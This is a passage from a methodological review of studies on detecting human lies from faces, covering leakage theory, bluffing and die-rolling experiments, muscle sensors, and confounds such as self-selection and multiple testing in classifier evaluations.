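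People may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong things or because there is little to see. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) contrasts these explanations because only the first implies that better instruction would help much. A game study at the University of Edinburgh provides some evidence for the first. Players could lie whenever they liked, and researchers coded more than 1,100 utterances for 19 supposed signs of lying, including shifts of gaze and eyebrow movements. Listeners picked up on the familiar signs within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers produced those signs more often when they were telling the truth.

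Teaching people to see leaked emotions did not help them detect lies in one experiment, which suggests that wrong beliefs are not the main problem. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues gave 90 people either the training program developed by Ekman's group, a bogus course or no training, then asked each person to judge five videos. The trained group did no better than the other two groups or than guessing. Co-author Chris Street said in *Study finds flaws in leading security lie detection training tool* (2019) that guessing would have done marginally better. Five videos per person is a small test, but the researchers knew of no earlier evidence that the training improved lie detection, although US airport screening already used it.

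Trainees in Matsumoto et al. (2012) became better at judging both truths and lies in videos about mock crimes, but not in videos of people giving opinions. The course taught verbal signs as well as facial ones, so the improvement may have come from listening more closely.

Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney argue that people detect lies unconsciously but hold back from saying so because accusing someone is socially risky. In one experiment they cite, people who had watched liars and truth-tellers recognised words such as "deception" faster after being shown a liar's face too briefly to notice it. In another, patients whose brain damage kept them from following speech judged lies with 60% accuracy, compared with 47% for healthy observers. This could be because words distract people from something useful in the face or voice. Ten Brinke and colleagues accept that the word-recognition effects are modest,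 and a small difference in recognition speed doesn't show which part of the face caused it.

### Telling the truth and trying to look dishonest

Most of these studies compare people who say something false with people who say something true, all of whom want to be believed. Zhou and colleagues added a third group of recordings, in which people said something true and wanted to be *disbelieved*.

They used the end of a card game in which the loser is whoever is left holding the Joker. The player has two cards, one of them the Joker. An opponent picks one and asks whether it is safe, and the player always answers "safe". There are three versions:

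- In the plain truth, the chosen card is safe and the player says so honestly.
- In the ordinary lie, the chosen card is the Joker, and the player wants the opponent to believe that it is safe.
- In the honest bluff, the chosen card really is safe. The player tries to look like a liar, so that the opponent will switch to the other card, which is the Joker.

Forty students in Shanghai played all three versions in random order. In each version the researchers took a still photograph, a silent video and a video of the player saying "safe". They told the players that 100 strangers would see the recordings, and offered a cash bonus if a deceptive performance led a stranger to take the Joker. OpenFace then measured 25 indicators, made up of 17 action units and measures of gaze direction, the eyelids, the pupils and the shape of the brows and mouth.

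The design helps separate two parts of an ordinary lie, the false statement and the wish to mislead, because an honest bluff involves only the wish to mislead. If that wish shows on the face, the lie and the bluff should share some movement that the plain truth lacks. If saying something false shows on the face, the lie should differ from both truthful versions. If people's faces mainly reflect the impression they want to give, the lie should resemble the plain truth, and the bluff should look different from both.

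The third pattern fits best. Compared with the plain truth, thirteen indicators were stronger in the bluff and only two were stronger in the lie. The averages below are on OpenFace's scale from 0 to 5.

| Movement | Plain truth | Ordinary lie | Honest bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip corners pulled up | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| Cheeks raised | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| Upper lip raised | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
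| Chin raised | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| Lip corners pulled down | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Bluffers also looked sideways more and narrowed their eyes. Their videos averaged 2.9 seconds, compared with 2.2 for lies and 2.0 for plain truths. The bluffers were acting out what they thought a liar looks like, and people who were really lying did little of this. A program trained to treat those exaggerated expressions as signs of lying would flag players whose statements were true.

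The last two rows of the table give the strongest evidence for a real cue. The chin and the lip corners moved more in both the lie and the bluff, as expected if the wish to mislead shows on the face, and raising the chin was also one of the cues that survived in the 2003 meta-analysis. But the differences between lie and truth are small. When Zhou and colleagues looked at photographs and videos separately, the chin distinguished lies from plain truths only in the photographs. With 25 indicators tested at the 5% level, about one would show a significant difference by chance even if lies and truths looked identical. The bonus is also a confound, because players could earn it only in the two deceptive versions and so had more reason to try hard in them.

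The experiment also involved a good deal of acting, because the researchers told players which strategy to follow and had them think about their expressions before filming. It shows how people behave when they deliberately manage their faces, but it doesn't establish what a frightened suspect would do.

### Whether higher stakes produce clearer cues

Supporters of leakage theory usually defend it by pointing to that suspect. They say that students in laboratories have no reason to feel guilt or fear, so they have nothing to leak. Shen and colleagues describe leakage as a claim about high-stakes lies in particular, meaning lies that carry serious rewards or punishments. On this view, the cues in the meta-analyses are weak because the lies were trivial.

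Hartwig and Bond tested this by comparing studies according to the liars' motivation. People in 16 of the samples had lied under real pressure, mostly to cover up a crime. The correlation between prediction and truth was 0.55 in those samples, 0.48 where people had moderate motivation, and 0.54 where they had none. It was 0.55 for statements made with strong emotion and 0.51 for other statements. None of these differences was statistically significant.

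A likely reason is that innocent suspects also have a lot at stake. Hartwig and Bond cite the 2006 meta-analysis of human judges, in which more motivated speakers looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying. If a classifier responds to the same signs of strain, higher stakes will lead it to flag more truthful people as well as more liars.

Supporters can answer that serious lies may produce different cues, even if they are no easier to detect overall. Hartwig and Bond did not examine that possibility, and 16 samples are not many. But the findings on particular cues conflict. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (Burgoon, 2018) contrasts the televised pleas, where liars showed traces of smiling, with a test for concealed knowledge. In that test, guilty people smiled more intensely and showed less contempt than innocent ones, the opposite of what one would have expected.

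The televised pleas were the strongest evidence for the high-stakes view. Ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, studied people who appealed to the public for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that relative. Deceptive pleaders more often raised their brows in a failed attempt to look sad, and showed slight smiles. Genuine pleaders more often contracted the muscles associated with grief. The raised brow and the smile, combined with two speech cues, fewer words and more tentative language, distinguished deceptive from genuine pleaders with 90% accuracy.

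Leanne ten Brinke later tested the same cues on new cases herself, with Sprigings and other colleagues, in *Behavioral detection of emotional, high-stakes deception* (2025). The study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. Only some of the cues appeared again. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the four cues together did no better than chance at separating the killers from the genuinely bereaved.

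## Experiments in which participants are told when to lie

In most laboratory studies of facial lie detection, researchers tell each participant whether to lie, so they can label the recordings without a verdict or a confession. The best of these studies use random assignment, meaning that chance determines who is told to lie.

### What random assignment settles

Random assignment makes the participants told to lie and those told to tell the truth alike on average before the experiment begins. If participants chose their own condition, outgoing people might prefer to lie and shy people to tell the truth, and a classifier could then do well by recognising lively faces. With random assignment, if a classifier distinguishes liars from truth-tellers among new participants more often than chance would explain, the instruction must have changed something in the recordings.

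Let X₁ be how much a person would smile after an instruction to lie, and X₀ how much the same person would smile after an instruction to be truthful. Researchers who give each participant one instruction see only one of these. With random assignment, the difference between the two groups' averages is still a fair estimate of the average of X₁ − X₀, which is the effect of the instruction. But an instruction to lie usually makes people do several things at once. If the effects simply add up, then

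effect of the instruction = effect of lying + effect of inventing + effect of extra effort + …

The experiment measures only the total. Doubling the number of participants makes that measurement more precise but does nothing to divide it up.

Chance can also leave small groups unbalanced. Samuels, Rugolon and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Detection in Dyadic Exchanges Using Multimodal Machine Learning*, randomly assigned 22 pairs of Swedish speakers to conversations in which one person either lied or told the truth. Of the 20 people in the lying pairs, 7 were aged 31 to 40, compared with 1 of the 24 in the truthful pairs. In such a sample, a classifier that responds to signs of age could appear to have a weak ability to detect lies.

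The labels reliably record only the instruction each participant received. A participant told to pretend to admire a disliked colleague may mention a virtue the colleague really has, but the whole clip still counts as a lie.

### When each person both lies and tells the truth

The Miami University database accounts for differences between people by having each participant both lie and tell the truth. According to *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the report on the deception-detection competition's first round, 80 people responded to standard prompts in a laboratory for 45 seconds at a time. Each made four statements, giving 320 clips, half of them lies.

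| | Claims to like the person | Claims to dislike the person |
|---|---|---|
| Really likes the person | Truth | Lie |
| Really dislikes the person | Lie | Truth |

Half of the lies and half of the truths are warm, and the rest are hostile. A classifier that detects only friendly talk will therefore score 50%, and so will one that detects only how the speaker feels. To do better, it has to detect the mismatch between how the speaker talks and feels, or something correlated with that mismatch. In the 1988 study of student nurses, liars and truth-tellers watched different films, so the study lacked this control.

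Recognising the speaker doesn't help either, since everyone lies twice and tells the truth twice. It can even reduce accuracy. Suppose researchers hold out one clip at a time, and the classifier gives that clip the more common label among the speaker's other three. If the held-out clip is a truth, the other three contain two lies and one truth, so the classifier labels it a lie. The reverse happens when the clip is a lie, so the classifier gets every clip wrong.

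Order, topic and preparation can still differ between a person's lies and truths:

- **Order.** Having half of the participants lie first balances the order but doesn't remove the work of switching. Samuels and colleagues warn that going back and forth between honesty and lying may itself create mental effort that ordinary liars don't experience.
- **Topic.** The Miami design balances liked and disliked people, but each statement still has its own content. Other experiments let the topic vary freely, so that a cheerful subject may turn up mostly in one condition.
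- **Preparation.** People may have had years to work out why they dislike someone, and only moments to think of reasons for liking them.

How accurately lies can be detected in a database's recordings depends on who builds the classifier. Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Deception Detection from Videos*, trained classifiers on facial expressions, gaze and head position in five datasets. Expressions were the most useful overall. The classifiers did better than chance, but worse on the datasets where little was at stake than on the courtroom footage. The researchers also tested the popular idea that false smiles pull up the corners of the lips without raising the cheeks. How closely the two movements went together varied between people and datasets, but it didn't differ between lies and truths.

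Labels can also fail to record whether the speaker lied. *Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) treats the Miami clips as unlabelled and derives its own labels from their accompanying ratings. A clip counts as truthful if more than 70% of viewers believed the speaker, and as deceptive otherwise. The researchers tried several rules and kept this one because it gave the highest accuracy. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict whom people believe, which is a poor guide to who was lying because people judge lies barely better than chance.

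### When one group lies and another tells the truth

Most of the other experiments give each participant a single role. Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, asked 100 volunteers to act out taking a packed suitcase to the airport. Fifty answered questions as themselves about a trip they were planning. The other fifty each received one of four short fake profiles and answered as that person. An animated border guard, controlled by a human operator, asked everyone the same 12 questions. The work grew out of the European border project iBorderCtrl.

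Khan and colleagues don't say that they assigned the roles at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Their tasks also differed, because when the guard asked for a surname, the truthful volunteers gave their own, while the others had to recall one they had just read.

The software recorded 36 measurements for each second of video. Sixteen covered the eyes, including blinks and half-closed lids, and the rest covered head movements and reddening or paling of the skin. The video yielded about 255,000 one-second slices, each labelled by the speaker's role. In each of ten runs, Khan and colleagues trained on 80 people and tested on the other 20.

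Average accuracy ranged from 72% to 78%, depending on the type of classifier. The best one, a random forest, correctly labelled 72% of the deceptive slices and 84% of the truthful ones. These figures are respectable for people the classifiers were not trained on, but they apply to one-second slices, not whole interviews. They may also be somewhat too high, because Khan and colleagues chose the classifiers' settings in earlier trials that split the entire dataset at random, so data from the people later used for testing had already influenced the settings.

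The choice of cut-off has a similar problem, because Khan and colleagues picked it after seeing the results for the test group. In one run, the random forest was 75% accurate at the usual cut-off of 0.5, 80% accurate at 0.35 and 89% accurate at 0.05. They recommend 0.35, where the two kinds of error were equally common. Researchers would need to test that cut-off on a new group to find out whether it works as well for other people.

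They also conclude that the eyes hold the most important clues. They ranked the measurements using principal component analysis, which finds the measurements that account for most of the variation in the data, whether or not that variation has anything to do with lying. They then repeated the test with the 24 highest-ranked measurements and got almost the same accuracy. But only 16 measurements concern the eyes, so at least eight of those 24 must have concerned the head or skin, and the comparison doesn't show how accurate the test would be with the eye measurements alone.

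Monaro, Maldera and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers with human judges in *Detecting deception through facial expressions in a dataset of videotaped interviews*. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, a later analysis of the same interviews. Thirty-two Italians talked about a holiday they had taken in the previous 12 to 18 months, and 30 talked about one they had made up. Each spoke freely for about two minutes and then answered unexpected questions, such as whether anything had forced a change of plan.

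The best classifier used action units from OpenFace. Its AUC was 72% for the free speech and 78% for the unexpected questions, while the human judges were 57% accurate. Comparing AUC directly with accuracy makes the gap look larger than it is. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for brain scans, those AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 66% and 71% on single recordings, which would still put the classifier 9 to 14 percentage points ahead of the judges.

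Monaro and colleagues take the higher score on unexpected questions as evidence that extra mental load makes liars easier to detect. But a classifier that detects effort would be just as likely to score higher on these questions, because a question about a changed plan is harder for someone who never took the holiday.

Loconte and colleagues trained classifiers on transcripts alone, and the best one distinguished the two groups with 77% accuracy on interviews left out of training. Speech moves the lips and jaw, so part of the facial difference may come from differences in what the two groups said.

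A follow-up by the same research group at the University of Padua did much worse. Silla (2022), *Detection of simple and complex deceits through facial micro-expressions*, tested three types of classifier on the faces of 95 players describing pictures in a phone game. No face appeared in both the training and test sets, and the results were around chance. The game differed from the holiday interviews in several ways, including clips that averaged under nine seconds and players who decided for themselves whether to lie, so the poor result can't be attributed to any one change. Still, it is no evidence that the success with holiday stories carries over to another kind of lie.

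Researchers still build datasets in which they decide who lies. *Comparing OpenFace and Deep Learning Models for Deception Detection in Video Calls* introduces recordings of mock online sales meetings in which participants were told to deceive. OpenFace worked well on these controlled recordings, but neural networks that estimate action units did better on harder footage from outside the laboratory. The choice of software can therefore affect a study's accuracy.

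### Watching the person who hears the lie

Two experiments recorded both people in a conversation. *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues* (Sen, Hasan and colleagues, 2017) describes an online game from the University of Rochester, with 151 pairs recruited on a crowd-work website. One player, the witness, memorised a picture, and the computer told the witness either to lie about it or to tell the truth. The other player, the interrogator, didn't know which. The interrogator first asked neutral questions, such as what the witness had worn the day before, and then questions about the picture.

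Lying witnesses smiled slightly more than honest ones, with an effect size below 0.10. A classifier relying on that difference alone would be about 52% accurate. The interrogators' faces differed more between the two conditions. Those who heard lies pulled up the corners of their lips more often (d = 0.40), which on the same assumptions would allow an accuracy of 58%. They also returned a larger share of the witness's smiles (d = 0.53, or 60%). These percentages are calculated from group averages, not from tests on new people.

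It is unclear why interrogators smile more at liars. They might be reacting to some sign of deceit, or smiling politely at a halting answer, which an honest witness with a bad memory could also give.

The university's account, *Using Data Science to Tell Which of These People Is Lying*, which the Association of American Universities (AAU) republished, reports that honest witnesses often tightened the muscles around their eyes without smiling. When the researchers replayed the videos, they found that this often happened while people were trying to remember the picture. A classifier trained on these recordings could learn to treat straining to remember as a sign of honesty, and would then label as honest a liar who was struggling to recall an invented story.

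The Swedish experiment was closer to an ordinary conversation. The speaker completed seven sentences, such as one beginning "One of my most cherished memories is when...", with either real or made-up experiences. The listener asked follow-up questions, and the two talked about each statement for two minutes. Samuels and colleagues told speakers in both conditions to rehearse beforehand, so that liars would be as familiar with their statements as truth-tellers.

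The researchers measured action units and gaze with OpenFace, and they also measured vocal features such as pitch and loudness. They trained each classifier on 21 pairs and tested it on the remaining one. Ten pairs were in the lie condition and 12 in the truth condition, so always answering "truthful" would have been 55% accurate.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speaker's face | 36–41% |
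| Both faces | 41–55% |
| Speaker's voice | 64% |
| Both voices | 64–68% |
| Both voices and the speaker's face | 41–77% |
| Both voices and both faces | 50–59% |

Classifiers trained on faces alone never exceeded the majority-class rate. The researchers reached 77% accuracy by training separate classifiers on the voices and the speaker's face, then combining their predictions with a small decision tree. When they added the listener's face to that combination, accuracy fell to 50%. This result does not support the Rochester finding that listeners' faces are informative, but 22 pairs are too few to refute it.

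The 77% also calls for caution because it is the best result among 24 combinations of data and method. It represents 17 correct answers out of 22. A classifier that guesses has less than a 1% chance of getting 17 or more right, but the chance that at least one of 24 independent attempts does so is about 18%. The attempts here used overlapping data, so the true figure is probably lower, though not negligible.

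Samuels and colleagues stress that this classifier made no false accusations. It flagged five of the ten lying pairs as deceptive and none of the 12 truthful pairs. With so few truthful pairs, though, a classifier that wrongly flags 22% of them in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The listeners were right 59% of the time, little better than the majority-class rate, and suspected only one of the ten liars.

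The small sample also limits what we can conclude from the poor results for faces. Samuels and colleagues argue that these results raise doubts about leakage theory, because leaked emotion should have made faces more informative. But a score of 9 out of 22, or 41%, is statistically compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 61%, so although the experiment found no usable signal in the face, it could easily have missed a modest one.

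### Which rival causes the designs exclude

The Swedish conversations and the border interviews both use separate groups, but they leave different explanations open.

| Rival cause | Border interviews | Swedish conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Still possible: liars had to recall a profile they had just read | Reduced by rehearsal, but liars still had to improvise answers to follow-up questions |
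| Arousal | Still possible: acting a part may be more exciting or embarrassing than being oneself | Still possible: both groups met a stranger, but only one had to deceive that stranger |
| Invented against remembered content | Still possible: liars used a profile and had to fill in whatever it left out | Still possible: the instruction was to invent |
| Rehearsal | Still possible: people know their own name and birthday far better than a new profile | Largely excluded for the prepared statements, but not for the follow-up answers |
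| Order | Excluded within an interview, since nobody did both and everyone got the same questions | Excluded within a conversation, for the same reason |
| Obedience | Still possible: only liars had to pretend to be someone else | Still possible: only liars had to misrepresent their own lives |

Random assignment also means that a stable trait, such as shyness or heavy eyebrows, could have been more common among the Swedish study's liars only by chance. In the border interviews, such a trait might have influenced who took which role.

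Both studies could narrow the list by adding people who say false things without deceiving anyone. In the border interviews, some volunteers could recite a fake profile to a guard who knows it is fake. The Swedish researchers could add speakers who invent memories for a listener who knows they are invented.

Without such groups, Khan and colleagues' result supports a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. Second-by-second eye and head movements can help show whether volunteers like theirs are answering from a borrowed profile or as themselves. The Swedish recordings don't support even this narrower claim for faces alone, because no face-only classifier separated the two conditions better than always giving the same answer would.

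## Experiments in which participants choose whether to lie

People who lie on request may only be following instructions, so some researchers let participants choose whether to lie. In these experiments, a false statement can earn money or win a game, and the researchers can check each statement against the facts.

Many of these studies build on a 2013 experiment by the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. They earned one Swiss franc per dot reported, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody asked them to lie or could catch them if they did. About 39% were entirely honest and 20% lied as much as they could, according to Dinges and colleagues. But Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had to infer these shares by comparing the reports with the even spread a fair die produces, so they didn't know which participants had lied. To train a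 classifier, researchers must also record the real rolls.

In *Experimental economics for machine learning*, Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues (2024) argue that methods from experimental economics could improve most datasets commonly used to train lie detectors. One such method is to pay participants according to what they claim, which gives them a reason to lie other than being told to.

### Who lies, and when

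When participants choose whether to lie, instead of being assigned at random, a classifier may learn to recognise the kind of person who chooses to lie. This problem is called self-selection.

Suppose men lie on 60% of trials and women on 40%, and a dataset contains 100 statements from each sex. A program that labels every man's statement a lie and every woman's statement truthful will correctly label 60 statements from each sex. Its accuracy is 60%, whereas always giving the same answer would score 50%, because lies and truths are equally common overall. Testing the program on new people doesn't reveal that it relies only on sex, because the new men also lie more often than the new women. Scoring the sexes separately does reveal it, because the program labels every man's statement a lie, including all the true ones.

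Age, confidence or boredom could have the same effect as sex. Using equal numbers of lies and truths from each participant, as the Miami University database does, controls for such differences. But participants also choose when to lie. A classifier may learn to detect disappointment if they lie mostly after bad luck, or tiredness if they lie mostly near the end of the experiment.

### Describing pictures and playing cards

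In *Bag-Of-Lies* (Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), 35 people each saw six to ten pictures and chose whether to describe each one truthfully. A smartphone filmed them, an eye tracker recorded their gaze and pupils, and some wore a headset that recorded brain activity. The 325 recordings average about nine seconds. Lies and truths are almost equally common, so always guessing the more common one gives 52% accuracy.

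Dinges and colleagues report that Gupta's group reached 55% accuracy from the video alone, 57% from the eye tracker, and 60% from video, sound and gaze together. Their own classifiers reached 57% at best. They split the recordings at random, so the same people could appear in both the training and test data. Part of the small margin over 52% could therefore come from recognising people who lied more often than others.

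Dinges and colleagues also point out that participants got no reward for lying, so they had little reason to care whether anyone believed them. Participants who described a picture falsely still had to make something up, as the museum visitors in Amsterdam did.

In *Machine Learning-based Lie Detector applied to a Novel Annotated Game Dataset*, Rodriguez Diaz, Aspandi and colleagues (2021) filmed 19 students playing a card game called Liar. A player puts cards face down and claims they have the same number as the cards already played. The next player can accept the claim and add more cards, or challenge it and turn the cards over. The liar takes the cards back if the claim was false, and otherwise the challenger takes them. The first player to run out of cards wins, which gives players a reason to be convincing. Extra cameras filmed the cards in the players' hands so the researchers could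 check each claim.

In this game, a player who accepts the previous claim but holds no card of the right number has to lie. The cards dealt therefore force some of the lies, which reduces self-selection but links lying to a bad hand. A classifier could learn to recognise players who are unhappy with their cards.

The dataset contains 417 statements, 170 of them lies, and the researchers classified single frames. In their most accurate method, they passed each frame through a network trained to recognise faces, then trained a smaller network on the output. This method scored 57.4% in a test meant to measure accuracy on new people, while methods based on simpler measurements of texture and edges reached 53% at most. But 58.4% of the frames came from true statements. Unless the researchers balanced the test data, which they don't mention doing, always answering "truthful" would have scored slightly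 higher than their best method.

Rodriguez Diaz and colleagues then trained and tested a separate classifier for each player. Average accuracy was 63% according to their abstract and 65% according to their results, but it ranged from 25% for one player to 98% for another. The classifiers for two players identified almost none of the frames in which those players were lying.

These averages may also be too high. A statement lasted about 38 frames, or a little over a second, and neighbouring frames look nearly identical. The researchers trained on some of a player's frames and tested on others, but they don't say whether they kept all the frames from a statement in the same set. If they split statements between the two sets, the classifier could succeed by matching a test frame to its neighbour in the training set.

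In two other tasks, people named a card or completed sentences about themselves, either truthfully or falsely. A classifier trained on one person doing these tasks was about 43% accurate on each of two other people.

### Muscle sensors on the face

A camera can miss movements that are too slight to visibly change the face. In *Lie to my face*, Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021) measured the electrical activity of the facial muscles instead. They stuck eight electrodes to the right side of each participant's face, five over the cheek muscle that pulls up the corner of the mouth and three over the muscle that draws the eyebrows together.

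Two participants sat facing each other. The sender heard the Hebrew word "kav" (line) or "etz" (tree) through an earphone, then said either that word or the other one. The receiver judged whether the sender had told the truth. Senders chose freely whether to lie, though the researchers encouraged them to avoid always lying or always telling the truth. Each participant made 80 statements with no reward for success, then 80 more with money at stake.

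This simple design rules out some of the confounds found in other studies. Senders didn't have to invent a story, and either word could be true or false, so the mouth movements needed to say it reveal little. Senders started speaking after 1.87 seconds when they lied and 1.89 seconds when they told the truth, so lying doesn't seem to have taken much extra effort.

The researchers analysed data from 40 people, after excluding six because of technical problems and two because they never lied. They trained a separate classifier for each person, and the classifiers' accuracy averaged 73.0% in the unpaid stage and 73.7% in the paid one. Receivers caught 48% of the lies, no better than chance.

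However, the 73% is an average of each person's best result. Shuster and colleagues tested every possible time window within three separate one-second periods of each trial, for both muscles. This gave about 30,000 overlapping windows per person in each stage, and they took the most accurate one. Even if the predictions from every window were random guesses, the best of just 100 independent windows would average about 64% accuracy on 80 trials. To find out how well a window works, the researchers would have to choose it using some trials and test it on others.

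To check whether chance alone could explain their results, they shuffled the "lie" and "truth" labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. Every participant's real data contained stretches that separated lies from truths better than the shuffled data did. This is good evidence of some difference between the two kinds of trial. But shuffling also breaks up any runs of lies, so if someone lied more towards the end of a stage, a gradual change in the electrode signal could produce a difference that passes this check.

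Participants lied more as the session went on, in 47.6% of trials in the first stage and 54.3% in the second. A program that answered "truth" throughout the first stage and "lie" throughout the second would be right 53% of the time. Shuster and colleagues avoided this error by analysing the stages separately. Within one stage, the rate of lying changed by only about four percentage points on average, but it may have changed much more for some individuals.

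In the second stage, a sender earned six points for a lie that the receiver believed, four for a truth that the receiver took for a lie, and two otherwise. Some truthful senders were therefore probably trying to look dishonest, like the bluffers in the Joker experiment, but their faces were still labeled as honest in the classifier's data.

### Whether a permitted lie is a lie

A card player who falsely claims to have put down two sevens, hoping the next player accepts it, is lying. The player has to remember the real cards, say something else and sound convincing, and loses if caught. Someone lying about a crime has to do much the same. If any of these activities shows on the face, a game is a reasonable place to look for it.

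In a bluffing game, everyone has agreed that false claims are allowed. The other players have no right to rely on what they hear, and the liar breaks no promise by misleading them. Arguably, a claim in such a game is a move, like a feint in fencing, and not an assertion. Even if it counts as a lie, it should cause less guilt and fear than a lie that betrays someone's trust, and according to leakage theory, those emotions give liars away. A successful bluff is also fun, which could change the face in the opposite direction.

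Games also produce many expressions unrelated to deception. *Exploring Deception Using Automatically Detected Facial Action Units* (Vinkemeier, 2020) studied videos of 64 people playing poker over a network. Some pairs exchanged so many facial expressions that signs of deception seemed difficult to separate from other social signals.

Which part of lying a classifier is supposed to detect matters more than whether the card game counts as lying. Researchers can use card players to study attempts to mislead someone, but not what happens when a person breaks a rule and fears the consequences.

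### Rolling dice for money

Vinkemeier wanted an experiment in which deception was *not* socially acceptable, and worked with two economists to adapt the die-rolling task. Students at the University of Nottingham watched a video of a rolling die, then clicked a button to report the number. Each dot was worth 5 pence, except that a six paid nothing. They did this 20 times while a webcam filmed them. The computer program selected the videos, so it had a record of every real roll.

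The 373 participants made 7,460 reports, of which 1,016 (13.6%) were false. Nearly all of the false reports must have been deliberate, because 99% of them increased the participant's pay, whereas careless clicks would have lowered it about as often as they raised it. Two-thirds of the participants never made a false report, and 19 people reported a five every time.

Misreporting a die roll for money is closer to ordinary cheating than bluffing in a card game is, but it has its own weaknesses as a model of lying. Participants clicked a button and didn't speak to anyone. They also knew that a camera was filming them, and they could have worked out that the computer had a record of their roll. A participant who realised this might have seen a false report as taking money on offer, without expecting to deceive anyone.

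Being recorded may also discourage lying. In Magdeburg, Dinges and colleagues filmed 101 people who rolled a real die once for up to €5, and told them that the experimenter would not see the recordings. Fifty-eight percent reported their roll truthfully, compared with the 39% who were entirely honest in the original private version. Differences between the two groups of participants may account for part of that gap.

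The Magdeburg experiment also shows how strongly lying can depend on the situation. Most people who rolled a one or a six, the two worst results, lied about it, while most of the others told the truth. The best classifier using all the facial, gaze and head measurements was 68% accurate, compared with 58% for always giving the more common answer. Its most useful measurements were estimates of emotion, especially fear, disgust and arousal. These emotions could be signs of lying or of having just rolled a one. Comparing liars with truth-tellers who rolled the same number would help separate the two explanations.

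In Nottingham, the researchers also tested whether stress changes how people lie. Before the task, some participants held a hand in water at 1–3°C for three minutes, and others used water at about body temperature. The remaining 65 participants did neither.

Vinkemeier first tried to measure facial movements with two action unit programs, but neither detected anything meaningful. The ten people with the highest nose-wrinkling scores weren't noticeably wrinkling their noses, but all wore glasses with large, dark rims. Glasses appeared in 169 of the videos, and 141 people had a hand on their face for at least a tenth of the time. Vinkemeier therefore switched to head movements and trained a simple classifier to separate people who had made any false report from people who had made none.

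| | Warm water | Cold water |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 151 | 157 |
| Made at least one false report | 58 (38%) | 41 (26%) |
| Classifier's accuracy | 62.3% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy of always answering "honest" | 61.6% | 73.9% |
| Dishonest participants caught | 5 of 58 | 21 of 41 |
| Honest participants wrongly flagged | 4 of 93 | 12 of 116 |

The classifier identified about half of the dishonest participants after cold water but fewer than one in ten after warm water, where it was barely more accurate than always answering "honest". Even the cold-water figure may be too high, because Vinkemeier chose the measurements and the size of the classifier after seeing how they performed on the same participants.

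The classifier also labeled participants, rather than individual reports, as honest or dishonest. It used the largest head movements a participant made in any of the 20 rounds, whether or not they lied in that round. Someone who lied once and turned away during a truthful report would count as a dishonest person who moved a lot. Vinkemeier chose this approach on the assumption that a dishonest person's truthful reports are part of the deception. With this approach, however, the result could reflect restless people being more willing to cheat. Comparing false and truthful reports from the same person could test that explanation.

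Sex is another possible explanation. Among the 373 participants, 42% of the men and 25% of the women made at least one false report. A program that flagged every man and cleared every woman would flag about 60% of the dishonest participants and clear about 60% of the honest ones, much like the program in the invented example. If men also moved their heads more, head movement would predict dishonesty even if nobody moved differently while lying.

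Vinkemeier concludes that stress makes lying easier to detect. But participants chose whether to lie, and the cold water appears to have reduced the number who did. The liars in the cold-water group may therefore have been different kinds of people from those in the warm-water group, even though the researchers decided who was in each group. Vinkemeier accepts that there is no proof that the movements indicate deception rather than stress.

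### Using one person's signs to judge another

Shuster and colleagues found that the facial muscle that best revealed lying differed between people. In the paid stage, the eyebrow muscle was more informative for 21 participants and the cheek muscle for the other 19. The split was also 21 to 19 in the unpaid stage, but the more informative muscle was not the same in both stages for every participant. The paid stage always came second, so either money or practice could have caused the change.

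If these differences are real, they make strangers harder to judge. Suppose each person has one telltale muscle out of two, and a classifier using only that muscle is 73% accurate. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, lies and truths then differ by about 1.2 standard deviations in that muscle. If the telltale muscle is unknown, a classifier can add the two signals together, but the other muscle contributes only noise, so accuracy falls to 67%. If people's usual muscle activity also varies by one standard deviation, accuracy falls to 62%. If half of people tense their telltale muscle when they lie and half relax it, the average difference disappears and the combined signal is no better than a guess.

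The classifier needs examples of the person being tested both lying and telling the truth, so more training data from other people can't fully solve this problem. Researchers can collect these examples over 80 rounds of a word game, but a border guard who meets a traveller for the first time has none. The guard could ask the traveller to tell a few practice lies, but the signs of instructed lies might not appear when the traveller chose to lie. Even good examples might not stay useful for long, since the muscle that revealed lies changed within a single session for some of Shuster's participants.

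## Recordings from courtrooms and television

Someone who misreports a die roll has almost nothing to lose, but a defendant who falsely denies a murder may spend life in prison if the jury doesn't believe the denial. Researchers can't ethically create lies with such high stakes, so some collect recordings of lies that people told for their own reasons. Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection*, complained that most earlier work relied on acted or artificially collected data. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, write that people in a laboratory may not be aroused or motivated enough for the findings to apply outside it.

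People who lie in courtroom and television recordings do so without being asked to. But researchers who use existing footage can't control who lies, what questions are asked, or how the room is lit, and they often can't be sure who lied. *Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is difficult to check whether the speakers in collections of street interviews and political speeches told the truth.

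### The Real-Life Trial collection

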